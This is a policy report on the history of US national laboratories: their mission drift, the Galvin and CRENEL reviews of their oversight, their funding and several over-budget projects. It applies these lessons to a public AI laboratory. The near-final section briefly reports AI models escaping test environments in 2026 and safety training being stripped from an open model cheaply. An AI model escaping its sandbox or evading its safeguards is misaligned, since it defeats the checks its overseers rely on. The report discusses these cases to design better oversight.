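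Private AI companies already withhold a lot of their research. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. A public laboratory would have less commercial reason for secrecy and could probably publish more. But its managers would still prefer to hide accidents and failed projects, so people who would be embarrassed by a disclosure should not decide whether to make it.

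## Did the laboratories keep to their missions?

The laboratories' first missions were narrow. Los Alamos designed bombs, while Argonne and Oak Ridge developed reactors and ways to extract plutonium. According to Power Magazine, the wartime laboratories were supposed to be temporary, but the AEC kept them open indefinitely. Many now work on subjects their founders never considered, including climate, proteins and AI. This is mission drift, in which an institution moves away from its assigned purpose, often towards whatever work has funding. It led the laboratories to join the Human Genome Project early, but also to spend years working on a nuclear-powered aeroplane.

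### Eight decades of new missions

Peter Westwick's history, *The National Labs*, follows six of the laboratories from 1947 to 1974. Hoddeson (2004), reviewing the book, says that Westwick treats them as a single system with the AEC at its centre. In the 1960s a "national laboratory" came to mean a multipurpose institution with facilities for outside researchers, a definition that did not include any task the laboratory could finish.

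By then the original work was running out at some sites. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Review* (1992), companies had entered nuclear power after 1954, and by 1959 some in the industry wanted the government to give them the laboratories' work or even close the laboratories. The AEC cancelled a fuel reprocessing plant that Oak Ridge had hoped to build, and the laboratory also expected to lose two reactor programmes. During the 1960s it expanded into desalination, civil defence and large-scale biology.

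Congress made such changes easier. In 1967 it recognised the laboratories' role in environmental and public health research, and in 1971 it let them work on non-nuclear energy, according to GAO's *National Laboratories Need Clearer Missions and Better Management* (1995). The 1973 oil crisis brought much more money for energy research. Los Alamos studied solar power, superconducting cables and ways to extract heat from dry rock deep underground. In the 1980s President Reagan shifted money back to weapons and missile defence, while Congress told the laboratories to pass more technology to industry.

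The collapse of the Soviet Union threatened the weapons laboratories' main work. Veggeberg's *In Hot Pursuit Of Post-Cold War Survival, Weapons Labs Seek Industrial Partnerships* described all three searching for new missions. A popular proposal was to help American companies compete with foreign ones, and in 1993 the Senate passed a bill that would have made the laboratories spend 20 per cent of their budgets on partnerships with industry and universities. AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995) reported that a task force under Robert Galvin of Motorola rejected industrial competitiveness as a mission in its own right. The newest mission is AI. Sandia and Los Alamos are taking part in the Genesis Mission, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Labs is ‘well positioned’ for Trump’s Genesis Mission*.

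### Why laboratories look for new work

A laboratory's staff and buildings remain when a project ends, so its director has to find new work for them. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge from 1955 until the AEC pushed him out in 1973, was unusually open about this problem. He accepted that the laboratories' missions had to change, but he thought the government had invested too much in the laboratories to abandon them. He organised a seminar to find "long-range, valid missions" that were big and important enough for Oak Ridge, and he expected most of them to lie outside nuclear energy.

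A good argument for doing this is that a team of chemists, biologists and engineers who know how to work together takes years to assemble. One expert GAO consulted warned that rebuilding such teams, once dispersed, could take many years and billions of dollars. Weinberg also wanted Oak Ridge to work on problems that affected human welfare, especially in biology. But a director can nearly always find some important problem that suits the existing staff, so this argument can't be used to decide when to close a laboratory.

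The money for new work comes from many offices. Before 1961 all of Oak Ridge's funding came from the AEC. Ten years later about 14 per cent of its $100 million budget came from other agencies. Even within DOE, each programme office chooses where to place its projects. One laboratory manager told GAO that DOE's programme managers did not care about a laboratory's mission: "They want to know where the talent is". Each decision may be sensible, since talented people are likely to do the work well, but nobody is deciding what the laboratory as a whole should do.

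Members of Congress protect the laboratories because the sites employ thousands of their constituents. In the 1960s, Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico won money for a large accelerator at Los Alamos against the Johnson administration's wishes. The title of Physics Today's *With Domenici's departure, DOE labs to lose their top Hill advocate* suggests that Senator Pete Domenici later became the laboratories' leading advocate in Congress. Laboratory directors also protect their own sites. Their attempt to act together in 1957, which Westwick calls the Yosemite Revolution, failed partly because each director defended his own laboratory.

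National laboratories very rarely close. *Preservation of the Laboratory Is Not a Mission* (Hallonsten and Heinze, 2016) studied DOE's ten science laboratories and their German counterparts. None had ever closed, although budgets had at times fallen sharply and many of the original missions had ended. The paper takes its title from a remark by the businessman David Packard, who led a White House review of federal laboratories in the early 1980s. The remark alarmed laboratory directors but led to no closures. In the mid-1990s, members of Congress proposed a commission to close laboratories, modelled on the one for military bases. Charles Curtis, the deputy energy secretary, and two colleagues wrote in *Fixing the National Laboratory System* (Issues in Science and Technology) that such proposals either attacked the wrong problems or were unlikely to succeed.

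SLAC, in California, shows how completely a laboratory can change without closing. It opened in the 1960s to study subatomic particles. In the early 1970s it built a ring in which electrons circulated and collided, and visiting scientists began using the X-rays that the electrons gave off as a by-product. By the early 1990s the X-ray users had taken over the ring. SLAC later turned part of its original accelerator into an X-ray laser, which opened in 2009, and by 2016 it ran no particle physics machines. The new work was excellent, and several Nobel Prizes in chemistry have depended on X-ray sources like SLAC's. Hallonsten and Heinze warn that SLAC's case does not show that the other laboratories renewed themselves equally well.

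Publicly funded laboratories also survived in Germany, under a different political system, which suggests that Congress is only part of the explanation. Private research laboratories are more vulnerable. Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor, shrank after the government broke up its owner, the telephone monopoly AT&T, in 1984, and a later owner ended most of its basic physics research in 2008. A company can close a laboratory that has lost its purpose or one that is still doing valuable work.

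### GAO's review in 1995

In January 1995, after a two-and-a-half-year study of the nine large laboratories that served several DOE programmes, GAO concluded that they lacked clearly defined missions. Their mission statements listed broad activities such as defence, energy and basic research, with no specific plan for each laboratory. One manager said the statements all looked remarkably similar, and another said, "we don't really have a mission". The three weapons laboratories were spending less than half their budgets on nuclear weapons.

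GAO thought this harmed work that crossed organisational boundaries. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, requires people who understand how weapons work, but DOE had put weapons design and non-proliferation in different laboratories under different assistant secretaries. GAO had warned about similar fragmentation in 1978, and other reviews followed in 1982, 1983, 1992 and 1993. DOE replied that its new strategic plan would address many of the problems. GAO welcomed the plan but noted that earlier reforms had not always changed much.

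The report is convincing that the laboratories' missions were confused, but less convincing that the confusion did harm. Much of the evidence came from interviews with laboratory managers, who had their own complaints about DOE, and GAO did not measure whether laboratories with clearer missions produced better research. GAO itself noted that the laboratories had won 25 of that year's 100 awards from a research magazine for significant new technology. The American Prospect (1992) had argued that the weapons laboratories' range was valuable in itself, because they would lose their flexibility and their capacity for lucky discoveries if they became single-purpose institutions.

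### The nuclear aeroplane and the desalination plants

The nuclear-powered bomber is the clearest case of a laboratory taking on work to keep itself going. At the end of 1947 the AEC decided to concentrate reactor development at Argonne, which left Oak Ridge without its main purpose. The Air Force wanted an aeroplane that could fly for days without refuelling, and Oak Ridge agreed to work on a reactor for it. Weinberg admitted in his 1994 memoir, *The First Nuclear Era*, that he had not believed in nuclear aeroplanes. The project was Oak Ridge's only way to keep developing reactors, and he thought a very hot reactor might be useful for something else.

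The main difficulty was the weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew from radiation. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after it had cost about $1 billion over 15 years, mostly outside Oak Ridge. No aeroplane ever flew on nuclear power. The laboratory did learn how to run a reactor on molten salt, and several companies are now trying to develop commercial versions. This was a real benefit, but the government could have funded molten-salt research without claiming to need a nuclear-powered aeroplane.

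Desalination is a less clear case. It came out of Weinberg's search for new missions, and Oak Ridge had some of the world's best chemists for the job. But the Department of the Interior already had an Office of Saline Water, whose managers were not keen to pay for research at Oak Ridge. The Secretary of the Interior and the AEC chairman arranged what Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls a "shotgun marriage". The work began with $600,000 a year in funding, and by 1965 about 100 researchers were studying desalination.

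Oak Ridge's desalination plans grew much faster than the technology. The laboratory designed "nuplexes", in which huge reactors on desert coasts would produce electricity and fresh water for farms. President Johnson liked the idea, and staff travelled to Israel, India, Mexico and other countries to help with plans. Weinberg privately warned the AEC chairman that the publicity had gone beyond what the programme could do, but he used this as an argument for more research money. By 1968 nuclear plants had become too expensive for the scheme to make sense. Nobody built a nuplex, although the laboratory's improved evaporator tubes were later put to use.

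Weinberg had sincere hopes for desalination, and two presidents thought it was in the national interest, so it would be unfair to call it make-work. But Oak Ridge needed new programmes, which gave its managers a reason to be optimistic about the cost of reactors.

### The Human Genome Project

DOE also helped start the Human Genome Project partly to give its laboratories something to do. In December 1984 it sponsored a meeting in Utah on whether new methods of analysing DNA could detect inherited mutations in the families of atomic bomb survivors. They could not do so at any affordable scale. But Charles DeLisi, the new head of DOE's health and environmental research, later read a draft report on these methods and had the idea of sequencing all human DNA. *The Human Genome Project* (Cook-Deegan, 1991) uses interviews, memos and personal notes to show that DeLisi and his colleague David Smith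 set out to establish a new mission for the laboratories.

DeLisi started the project quickly, with $4.5 million from DOE's existing 1987 budget. In December 1986 DOE agreed a multi-year budget with the White House, seven weeks before its scientific advisers first discussed what the project should cost. At least seven of the 14 advisers had doubts about giving DOE a blank cheque. They still supported DOE leading the project because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, seemed to be doing little.

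Domenici supported the genome project because he wanted the two laboratories in New Mexico, which depended mostly on weapons and defence work, to have a purpose that would last beyond the Cold War. At a meeting on the laboratories' future in May 1987 he asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, recalled in Physics Today that Domenici insisted on hearing from drug companies and universities before backing it.

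Many biologists opposed the project to sequence the human genome. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years, and others feared that it would take money from small research grants. *Notes from a Revolution*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by three scientists who had led DOE's biology programme, agrees that 100 years was about right for the technology of 1985. But sequencing machines improved rapidly. NIH joined and became the larger partner, and a private company, Celera, competed with the public project. Scientists completed the sequence in 2003, apart from some difficult gaps.

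The laboratories were better prepared for the genome project than their critics realised. DOE and its predecessors had studied genetics since the 1940s because they needed to know what radiation does to living things. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project* adds that Los Alamos had already developed GenBank, a database of DNA sequences, and that Los Alamos and Livermore could sort human chromosomes. The former programme leaders conclude that a laboratory with varied skills can do things that nobody planned for. They are right about this case, but people remember the genome project because it succeeded. A fair judgement of diversification would also count the side projects that led nowhere, and nobody seems to have counted them.

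Weinberg and DeLisi were both looking for missions and both had capable staff, so motives and skills would not have predicted which project would work. Desalination depended on cheap nuclear power, which Oak Ridge's chemists could not provide. The genome project's main obstacle was the cost of sequencing, which the project itself was meant to reduce. The project also had a specific end point, and NIH had the expertise to notice if DOE's biology was poor. A public AI laboratory could ask whether the success of any proposed new work depends on someone else's breakthrough, when the work would be finished, and which outside experts want the result enough to help pay for it.

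### What a yearly deliverable did for the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories regained a clear mission in the 1990s. After the United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, their mission became stockpile stewardship, the upkeep of existing warheads without such tests. In 1995 President Clinton required an annual judgement on whether the warheads remained safe and reliable, and Congress later wrote this into law. Each laboratory director must sign an assessment and state whether the country needs to resume testing. The energy and defence secretaries can add comments but must send the directors' assessments to the president unaltered.

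This gave the staff a definite question to answer every year. They built supercomputers to simulate explosions, used X-rays to photograph mock warheads as they imploded, and took old warheads apart to look for corrosion and cracks. They also studied how quickly plutonium deteriorates, and in 2006 they concluded that the plutonium cores of most US warheads would last at least 85 years, much longer than earlier official estimates. Outside scientists who reviewed the work broadly agreed. The finding weakened the NNSA's case for quickly building a large new plutonium factory, so a laboratory trying only to win more work would have had little reason to publicise it.

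The laboratories remained large and expensive under stewardship. Some critics called the program a payment for accepting a ban on testing, and it was broad enough to justify very expensive machines. Livermore's giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, had three official purposes: weapons research, fusion energy and basic science. It missed its 2012 deadline for getting more energy from a fuel pellet than the laser delivered, and succeeded ten years later. The directors' assessments also have a weakness, because without a test nobody can find out whether they were wrong.

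### Could an AI laboratory keep to its purpose?

If Congress founded a laboratory to test whether frontier AI is dangerous, its staff would know how to measure a model's skill at breaking into computers, so an intelligence agency might pay them to build hacking tools. They would need models to experiment on, and because models soon become obsolete, they would ask to train newer and more capable ones. DOE's science offices might offer them money to apply AI to batteries or fusion. Each request would probably be reasonable, as it was for SLAC to let visitors use its spare X-rays. After ten years, most of the staff might be improving or using AI, with a few still testing it.

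A new administration can also change the mission directly. The Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025, under a new president, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added job of helping American companies compete. A mission written into law would have been harder to change, though Congress could still have withheld funding.

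A public project to build powerful AI might instead continue after the reason for it has gone. In the early 1960s Los Alamos was developing a nuclear rocket, Project Rover, which supporters hoped would take people to Mars. The president's science advisers worried that no planned space mission needed it, and they persuaded the government to drop the flight test and limit the project to research. It still continued until 1973. If the government started an AI project to beat China and private companies then overtook both the project and China, thousands of staff and several members of Congress would have reasons to find the project another purpose. But AI chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so the government would at least have to decide regularly whether to buy new ones.

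Private AI companies also drift from their missions. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a profit-making arm because it needed far more money for computers and staff, and in 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may pursue social goals as well as profit. In July 2023 it promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Public ownership would remove the pressure from investors and customers to sell a product, but a public laboratory would still need money from programme offices and Congress, and would be tempted to do what they want.

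A laboratory's charter could limit this by setting an end date, which has worked before. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed wartime radar, employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak and closed at the end of 1945. Many of its scientists had come from universities and could return to them. Los Alamos was founded for the same war but stayed open. It had its own remote town, and the government still wanted bombs. An AI project that borrowed staff from companies and rented its computers would be easier to close than one with a permanent campus. An end date would be much less effective if Congress could extend it without requiring evidence that the work was still necessary.

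Having a single customer would help a testing laboratory more than a research laboratory. If one agency had to decide whether each new model was safe enough for government use, it could demand a signed assessment by a fixed date, as the president does for warheads. The charter could cap paid work for anyone else at, say, 10 per cent of the budget. This would leave some room for another project like the genome project, although DeLisi might have found it too little. The customer would have to be willing to hear bad news, because a laboratory that depends on one agency has a strong reason to please it.

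Making operators compete for the contract every few years would probably do the least to keep a laboratory to its mission. The company that won the Los Alamos contract in the 2000s kept the site, most of the staff and the mission. The sponsor of a federally funded research and development center already reviews it before renewing the agreement, but an outside body could do this better, especially if it had to recommend closure unless it found a specific task that still needed doing.

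## Did government oversight make the laboratories better or worse?

The government has hardly ever closed a national laboratory, but it closely supervises the laboratories' daily work. Reviewers have complained for decades that this wastes scientists' time. Auditors and watchdog groups reply that the contractors who run the laboratories need supervision, because they have lost property, overspent on buildings and had serious accidents. Both sides have evidence, partly because "oversight" covers activities as different as a panel of physicists reviewing an accelerator's design and an official approving a plane ticket.

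### How control passes from Congress to the laboratory

Congress controls the laboratories mainly through their budgets. It divides DOE's money into programmes and projects, and DOE's programme offices divide it again into numbered accounts. Glauthier and colleagues traced the weapons budget for fiscal 2014. One appropriation became 70 programmes and projects, then 321 accounts, and finally 1,278 separate pots of money at the sites. Unspent money from earlier years raised the total to 2,369. A laboratory cannot freely move money between these pots. At the NNSA, a transfer between the largest categories needed approval from Congress if it exceeded $5 million or 10 per cent, whichever was lower. Approval took three to six months.

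Below Congress, a programme office at DOE headquarters decides what work it wants. A site office next to the laboratory manages the contract and inspects the work. Support centres supply specialists such as property lawyers, and some centres also have approval powers. The energy secretary's safety and security inspectors, DOE's inspector general and GAO can also examine the laboratory.

A single request may need approval from several of these offices. Glauthier and colleagues repeat a saying that virtually anyone in the chain can say no, but only the top can say yes. Each office also adds its own caution, because officials may get the blame for approving a mistake but are unlikely to get it for causing a delay.

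The number of approvals seems to matter less than how long people have to wait for them. The law required DOE to review every small research project that laboratory directors paid for from their discretionary funds, and it did 1,662 of these reviews in fiscal 2014. In February 2015 a commission suspected in its *Interim Report* (Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues, 2015) that this was excessively costly. By October both DOE and the laboratories had told the commission that the reviews were not burdensome, though the commission still disliked them in principle.

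### The Galvin task force

The task force under Robert Galvin of Motorola made the best-known attack on this system in February 1995. It concluded that government ownership and operation of the laboratories did not work well. Contractors were supposed to run the laboratories, but the task force thought the government was running them in practice. It traced the problem to Congress, which prescribed the laboratories' work in great detail and was preoccupied with accountability. DOE then wrote even more detailed rules to avoid being accused of neglecting Congress's wishes, and the laboratories hired people to deal with those rules.

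The task force collected many examples. Some large laboratories had to meet about 30,000 individual requirements, and a laboratory might have 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year. At least 12 layers of management separated the assistant secretary in charge of weapons work from a scientist at the bench. After one contractor's employee had a car accident, everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons. Cohon and colleagues quote the task force's conclusion that the system caused "poor morale and gross inefficiencies".

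Senior auditors told the task force that they had to check the laboratories' procedures because they saw little finished product to check. Research may take ten years to prove useful, but an auditor can see immediately whether someone has filled in a form. Auditors of an AI safety laboratory would have the same difficulty, because the accidents it prevents are hard to count.

The task force took much of its evidence from people who had to follow the rules, and it exaggerated the contrast with business. It wrote that private companies rarely inspect their suppliers' processes, but Motorola itself had told its suppliers in the late 1980s to apply for a national quality award or risk losing its business. The safety figures are stronger evidence. Spending on environment, safety and health at 13 DOE laboratories doubled between 1985 and 1990, while lost working days and radiation exposure stayed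 the same or got worse. Some of the money may have reduced pollution or the risk of rare accidents, which these measures would not show, but the spending evidently did little for everyday safety.

The task force wanted to replace the contracts with one or more non-profit corporations, each under a board of trustees. The government would become a customer of the laboratories instead of their manager, and ordinary regulators would take over from DOE. Neither Congress nor DOE adopted the plan. DOE kept the contracts, promised to cut its rules and set up a Laboratory Operations Board to oversee reform. A corporation might not have solved the problem, because it would have spent about $6 billion of public money a year and Congress would still have wanted to know how that money was used.

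### The 2015 commission and its predecessors

Twenty years later, Glauthier and colleagues on the CRENEL commission found much the same problem, which they called "broken trust", and blamed both DOE and the laboratories. Laboratories hid emerging problems and contacts with Congress from DOE, and quietly started programmes to claim new fields before their rivals did. DOE responded with more milestones, more rules and tighter limits on how the laboratories could spend their money, which gave them further reason to withhold information.

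Many of the commission's 36 recommendations would have let laboratories earn more freedom. Every year, each laboratory and DOE would agree on a plan of under ten pages, which the laboratory would carry out without asking permission for each step. DOE would tighten control only of laboratories that performed badly. It would keep its special rules for nuclear, highly hazardous and secret work, but use ordinary federal, state and national standards elsewhere. The commission also wanted contractors to receive a fixed fee, because it thought basing fees on yearly evaluations encouraged box-ticking. Los Alamos's operator could earn up to $63.4 million through its evaluation.

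Few of these ideas were new, because the dozens of earlier reviews had repeatedly made the same criticisms. Cohon and colleagues thought the reviews had achieved little partly because many of the faults needed Congress and DOE to act together. Each panel also dissolved after reporting, and nobody was responsible for following up its advice. Even creating the NNSA, the largest reform of the period, had done little to improve the management of weapons programmes.

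Another reason, according to the National Academies' *Report 2 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2018), was that the NNSA kept starting reforms without saying what problem each was meant to solve or collecting data to show whether it had worked. The agency's 2016 reform plan closely resembled a list of reforms it had sent to Congress in 2012.

CRENEL had some effect. A year after its report, Glauthier (2016) told the energy secretary that DOE had cut the number of directives under major revision from 90 to 24. A new contract let SLAC follow Stanford's policies on personnel and computer security instead of DOE's. But changes at headquarters did not always reach the laboratories. One weapons laboratory expected up to 40 per cent fewer local inspections, while two other sites showed little sign of change. Glauthier worried most that the next administration would reverse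 the progress.

### The case for closer supervision

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, strongly disagreed with the commission. Its *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* argued that trusting the weapons laboratories' contractors was dangerous. The three weapons laboratories had accounted for two-thirds of the financial penalties against all 17 national laboratories over 20 years. Sandia had illegally used public money to lobby the government, and a senator cited reports of 76 thefts at Los Alamos in 2015. POGO especially objected to the proposal to rely more on local inspections, because GAO and the inspector general had repeatedly found waste that the site offices missed.

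The penalties are weaker evidence than they first appear. The weapons laboratories had nearly half of the system's staff, did its most hazardous work and received more inspections, so one would expect them to pay a disproportionate share. They also incurred these penalties under the heavy supervision that POGO wanted to keep. But POGO makes a good point about local inspectors. Officials who work beside a laboratory every day may come to accept its habits, which an outsider is more likely to question.

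A 2014 accident shows that the value of oversight depends on what inspectors check. Los Alamos staff packed nitrate waste into drums with an organic, wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral one. The litter could react with the waste, and one drum burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The repository stopped taking waste for almost three years. The laboratory's written procedure had called for organic litter, so an inspector checking whether staff followed it would have found nothing wrong. The accident might have been prevented if a chemist had checked the procedure itself. DOE's investigators blamed both the laboratory and the federal offices that were supposed to supervise it.

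Weak supervision has also been expensive. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, published in July 2026, reports that the NNSA's own analysis found it had been late to discover large cost increases at a new uranium plant in Oak Ridge because it oversaw the contractor poorly and had unreliable data. Glauthier and colleagues thought that DOE already had good rules for managing construction, but that its staff too often followed them "in form but not in substance". When the rules merely recommended an independent cost analysis, managers often skipped it to save time.

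### Are the science laboratories a fair comparison?

The science laboratories get on better with DOE than the weapons laboratories do, and they also have fewer inspections and a better record on construction. GAO removed the Office of Science from its list of high-risk programmes in 2009, but the NNSA is still on it. In 2014 the weapons laboratories spent 85 cents on overheads for every dollar of direct costs, compared with 58 cents at DOE's other laboratories and 57 cents at leading research universities.

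These differences do not prove that lighter control improves performance. The weapons laboratories handle plutonium and have to pay for guards, which the commission counted as overhead. Some of their buildings have no close equivalent, so the cost of those buildings is hard to estimate. Commercial contractors, not the laboratories, manage most of the NNSA's largest projects. Good performance may also lead to lighter control, because DOE has less reason to interfere with a laboratory that performs well.

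The government also controls the science laboratories closely in some respects. Their budget was split into 1,054 pots in fiscal 2014, which made it nearly as fragmented as the weapons budget. Outside scientists review each of the Office of Science's research programmes at least every three years. In 2008 GAO partly credited the office's success in construction to frequent independent peer reviews, which found problems before they affected cost or schedule. But the office makes fewer redundant demands on its laboratories. For example, it has a single point of contact for requests for information, so that ten laboratories do not all have to answer a question that one could answer.

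The weapons laboratories could copy some of this, although secrecy limits who can serve on their review panels. But peer review alone is not enough. DOE began using it more often on construction projects elsewhere around 2011, yet several of the NNSA's biggest projects still went far over budget.

### The March 2025 memorandum

In early 2025 DOE asked the laboratories how to improve their efficiency, and all 17 directors signed a letter of proposals. On 21 March Energy Secretary Wright (2025), in *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution*, ordered several of the changes "to be implemented immediately". The most important change loosened control of construction and major equipment projects. The existing rules required projects over $50 million to get federal approval at each stage, from the first proposal to the start of operations, and to undergo a series of independent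 reviews. By GAO's count, DOE had 80 such projects at the laboratories and weapons plants in January 2026.

| Estimated cost | Projects | What the memorandum changed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $300 million | 41 | Laboratory directors can approve each stage, and most independent reviews become optional |
| $300 million to $1 billion | 25 | DOE requires reviews only at certain decision points, if the project is going well |
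| Over $1 billion | 14 | Nothing |

John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, explained the directors' reasoning in *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs* (Zhang, 2025). He said the full process makes sense for a complicated scientific machine but adds little to an office building, and that $50 million buys less than it used to. Wright told Fox News that laboratory leaders said a building could cost them 60 per cent more than it would cost a business across the street. That figure comes from people who wanted the rules changed, and it does not show how much of the extra cost came from reviews.

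Two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, objected that 53 per cent of DOE's project portfolio was already missing its targets for cost or schedule. But that portfolio includes the huge projects that the memorandum did not affect, and every project in it had gone through the old reviews. The figure shows that DOE has a serious problem with construction, but it does not show that small projects need more supervision.

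DOE was expected to act immediately, but a year later it had still not rewritten its project rules, partly because a senior official in charge of revising them had left. The Office of Science gave laboratory directors approval powers over 20 projects at nine laboratories anyway. It kept eight others under federal control, for reasons that included staff shortages, poor performance and nuclear hazards. The NNSA's lawyers advised that only federal employees could legally hold these powers, so the agency delegated none of them and looked for ways to cut reviews instead.

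GAO found that it was too early to tell whether the changes had saved money or done harm. Officials at the Office of Science said that laboratory directors already checked the same documents as federal officials, so removing the second check might save time. GAO's main concern was the loss of reviews, especially peer reviews. DOE officials took the memorandum to mean that projects below $1 billion no longer needed peer reviews, because these take place between the formal decision points. A project might then go years without an outside expert examining it, and the looser rules would have removed one of the few controls supported by evidence. Managers can still ask for a review, but those whose projects are in trouble may be the least likely to do so. DOE also has fewer people to check projects, since its Office of Project Management lost about 60 per cent of its staff in 2025, according to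 GAO.

DOE had set no specific goals for the change, and the Office of Science had no estimate of how much it would save. After GAO criticised this, DOE agreed that by September 2027 it would compare streamlined projects with similar ones under the old rules. The comparison will probably make the new rules look better than they are, because the Office of Science chose which projects to delegate and excluded some that were already in difficulty. DOE would learn more if it picked some of the suitable projects for delegation at random.

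### Which checks would an AI laboratory need?

Training a frontier model can take months, but its managers make many decisions within days, such as whether to restart after a failure, change the training data or move computers to a more promising method. They could not wait three to six months for permission to move money between budget lines. CRENEL's short yearly plan would suit them better, because the sponsor would approve a total amount of computing power and a list of purposes, and the laboratory could then start ordinary training runs without asking again.

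An AI laboratory should require outside approval for steps that could do serious damage or couldn't be undone, such as giving a model with strong hacking skills access to the internet, copying its weights to another site or releasing it. DOE sorts construction projects by price because its main worry is wasted money, but price would be a poor guide to which AI decisions need closer review. A data centre can cost billions of dollars and put little at risk except the budget, while a small change to a model can be dangerous. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

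The reviewers for these steps should be technical experts from outside the project, with access to the model and the power to stop the work. They should have a deadline of perhaps three days. If they miss it, the decision should go to one named official, because treating silence as approval would let a dangerous step through whenever the reviewers were busy.

The escapes from test environments that AI companies disclosed in July 2026 show the difference between a check that prevents harm and one that only records compliance. Anthropic's escapes began with a misunderstanding about internet access. If the project leader had been required to sign a form confirming that the test was isolated, they would have signed it in good faith and the escapes would still have happened. An engineer who tried to reach the internet from inside the test could have found the mistake in minutes.

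Requiring approval for travel, pay rises and routine purchases does almost nothing to prevent this kind of accident. A public laboratory still has to account for its money, but auditors can examine a sample of these decisions afterwards, which would catch a good deal of theft and waste without delaying research. Computer logs are more useful if someone reads them.

A private AI company avoids much of this paperwork because its executives can approve a training run themselves. That makes it faster, but nobody outside the company may have to agree before it takes a dangerous step. A public laboratory is more likely to have too much oversight, since Congress and DOE tend to respond to one laboratory's failure by imposing a rule on all of them. A private company that took enough public money would probably face such rules too.

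To limit approvals, the laboratory could record how long each one takes and how often it changes a decision. It could drop any approval that had changed no decisions in two years, unless it exists to prevent a rare disaster. The laboratory could test that kind by secretly submitting a plan with a serious mistake and seeing whether the reviewers notice.

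## Could a government laboratory get steady money, enough computers and the right staff?

The national laboratories get most of their money from Congress one year at a time, and a public AI laboratory would probably depend on the same process. It would also have to compete for chips and researchers with companies that spend far more. The national laboratories have bought some of the world's best scientific computers with annual funding, but never on the scale of today's leading AI companies.

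### How Congress pays for long projects

The US Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The president proposes a budget, committees in the House and Senate each write a spending bill, and the two chambers must agree on one version before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. They usually miss this deadline. Congress then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level and normally stops them from starting anything new. If Congress passes neither a spending bill nor a continuing resolution, much of the government shuts down.

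DOE's fiscal 2026 appropriation became law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). During an earlier 43-day shutdown, the NNSA sent home about 1,400 federal employees. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the laboratories have been working in fiscal 2027 under stopgap funding that runs out on 11 December 2026.

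The laboratories have some protection against late budgets. Most of DOE's research money does not expire at the end of the year, so a laboratory can save some of it and keep working for a few weeks without a new budget. This helps less with a large construction project, whose annual costs rise steeply once building starts. If a project needs $200 million this year and $600 million next year, a stopgap budget may hold it at $200 million. Its managers then have to postpone contracts while still paying their staff, which raises the total cost.

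Congress could avoid this by approving the whole cost at the start, as it does for most warships. It rarely does so for laboratories, partly because one big machine would take a large share of a year's science budget. A good reason to keep annual votes is that they let elected politicians stop a project that is going badly.

Even an appropriation does not guarantee that the money will reach researchers. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, had withheld about a fifth of its main research budget over the past year. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) described a related dispute at DOE, where GAO found that the department's own figures for fiscal 2025 did not fully match what Congress had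 appropriated, because DOE had shifted money from wind and solar energy to water and geothermal energy.

### Three machines that went over budget

| Project | Early estimate | Final cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting Super Collider | $4.4 billion (1987) | About $2 billion spent, with the estimate for completion above $10 billion | Congress cancelled it in 1993 |
| Mirror Fusion Test Facility | About $94 million (late 1970s) | $372 million | DOE shelved it on completion in 1986 |
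| National Ignition Facility | About $1.2 billion (1997) | About $3.5 billion | Finished in 2009, achieved ignition in 2022 |

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that would have sent protons around an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas. Twenty-five states competed to host it. Once DOE had chosen Texas in 1988, politicians from the other states had much less reason to vote to fund it. Engineers then decided that the magnets needed a wider opening, and by 1991 the cost estimate was over $8 billion. DOE had also counted on large contributions from abroad, especially from Japan, which never agreed to pay.

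In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed cutting annual spending on the collider by extending construction by three years, which raised the total cost again. That October the House voted against the project by roughly two to one, and Congress ended it after workers had dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel. The collider had survived several earlier votes, but it needed approval every year, so a single defeat could end it. In 2012 European and American physicists found the Higgs boson, one of the collider's main targets, at a smaller machine near Geneva.

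The Mirror Fusion Test Facility at Livermore was meant to hold hot plasma in a straight tube, with strong magnetic fields at each end to keep it from escaping. New results suggested that too much plasma would leak out, so the laboratory redesigned the machine during construction and made it much larger. Officials held the opening ceremony on 21 February 1986, and DOE shut the machine down without running any fusion experiments. The fusion budget was shrinking, and the department preferred to spend what was left on tokamaks, which hold plasma in a ring. Tokamaks looked more promising by then, so DOE may have been right to drop the mirror machine, but dropping it a few years earlier would have saved most of the $372 million it cost.

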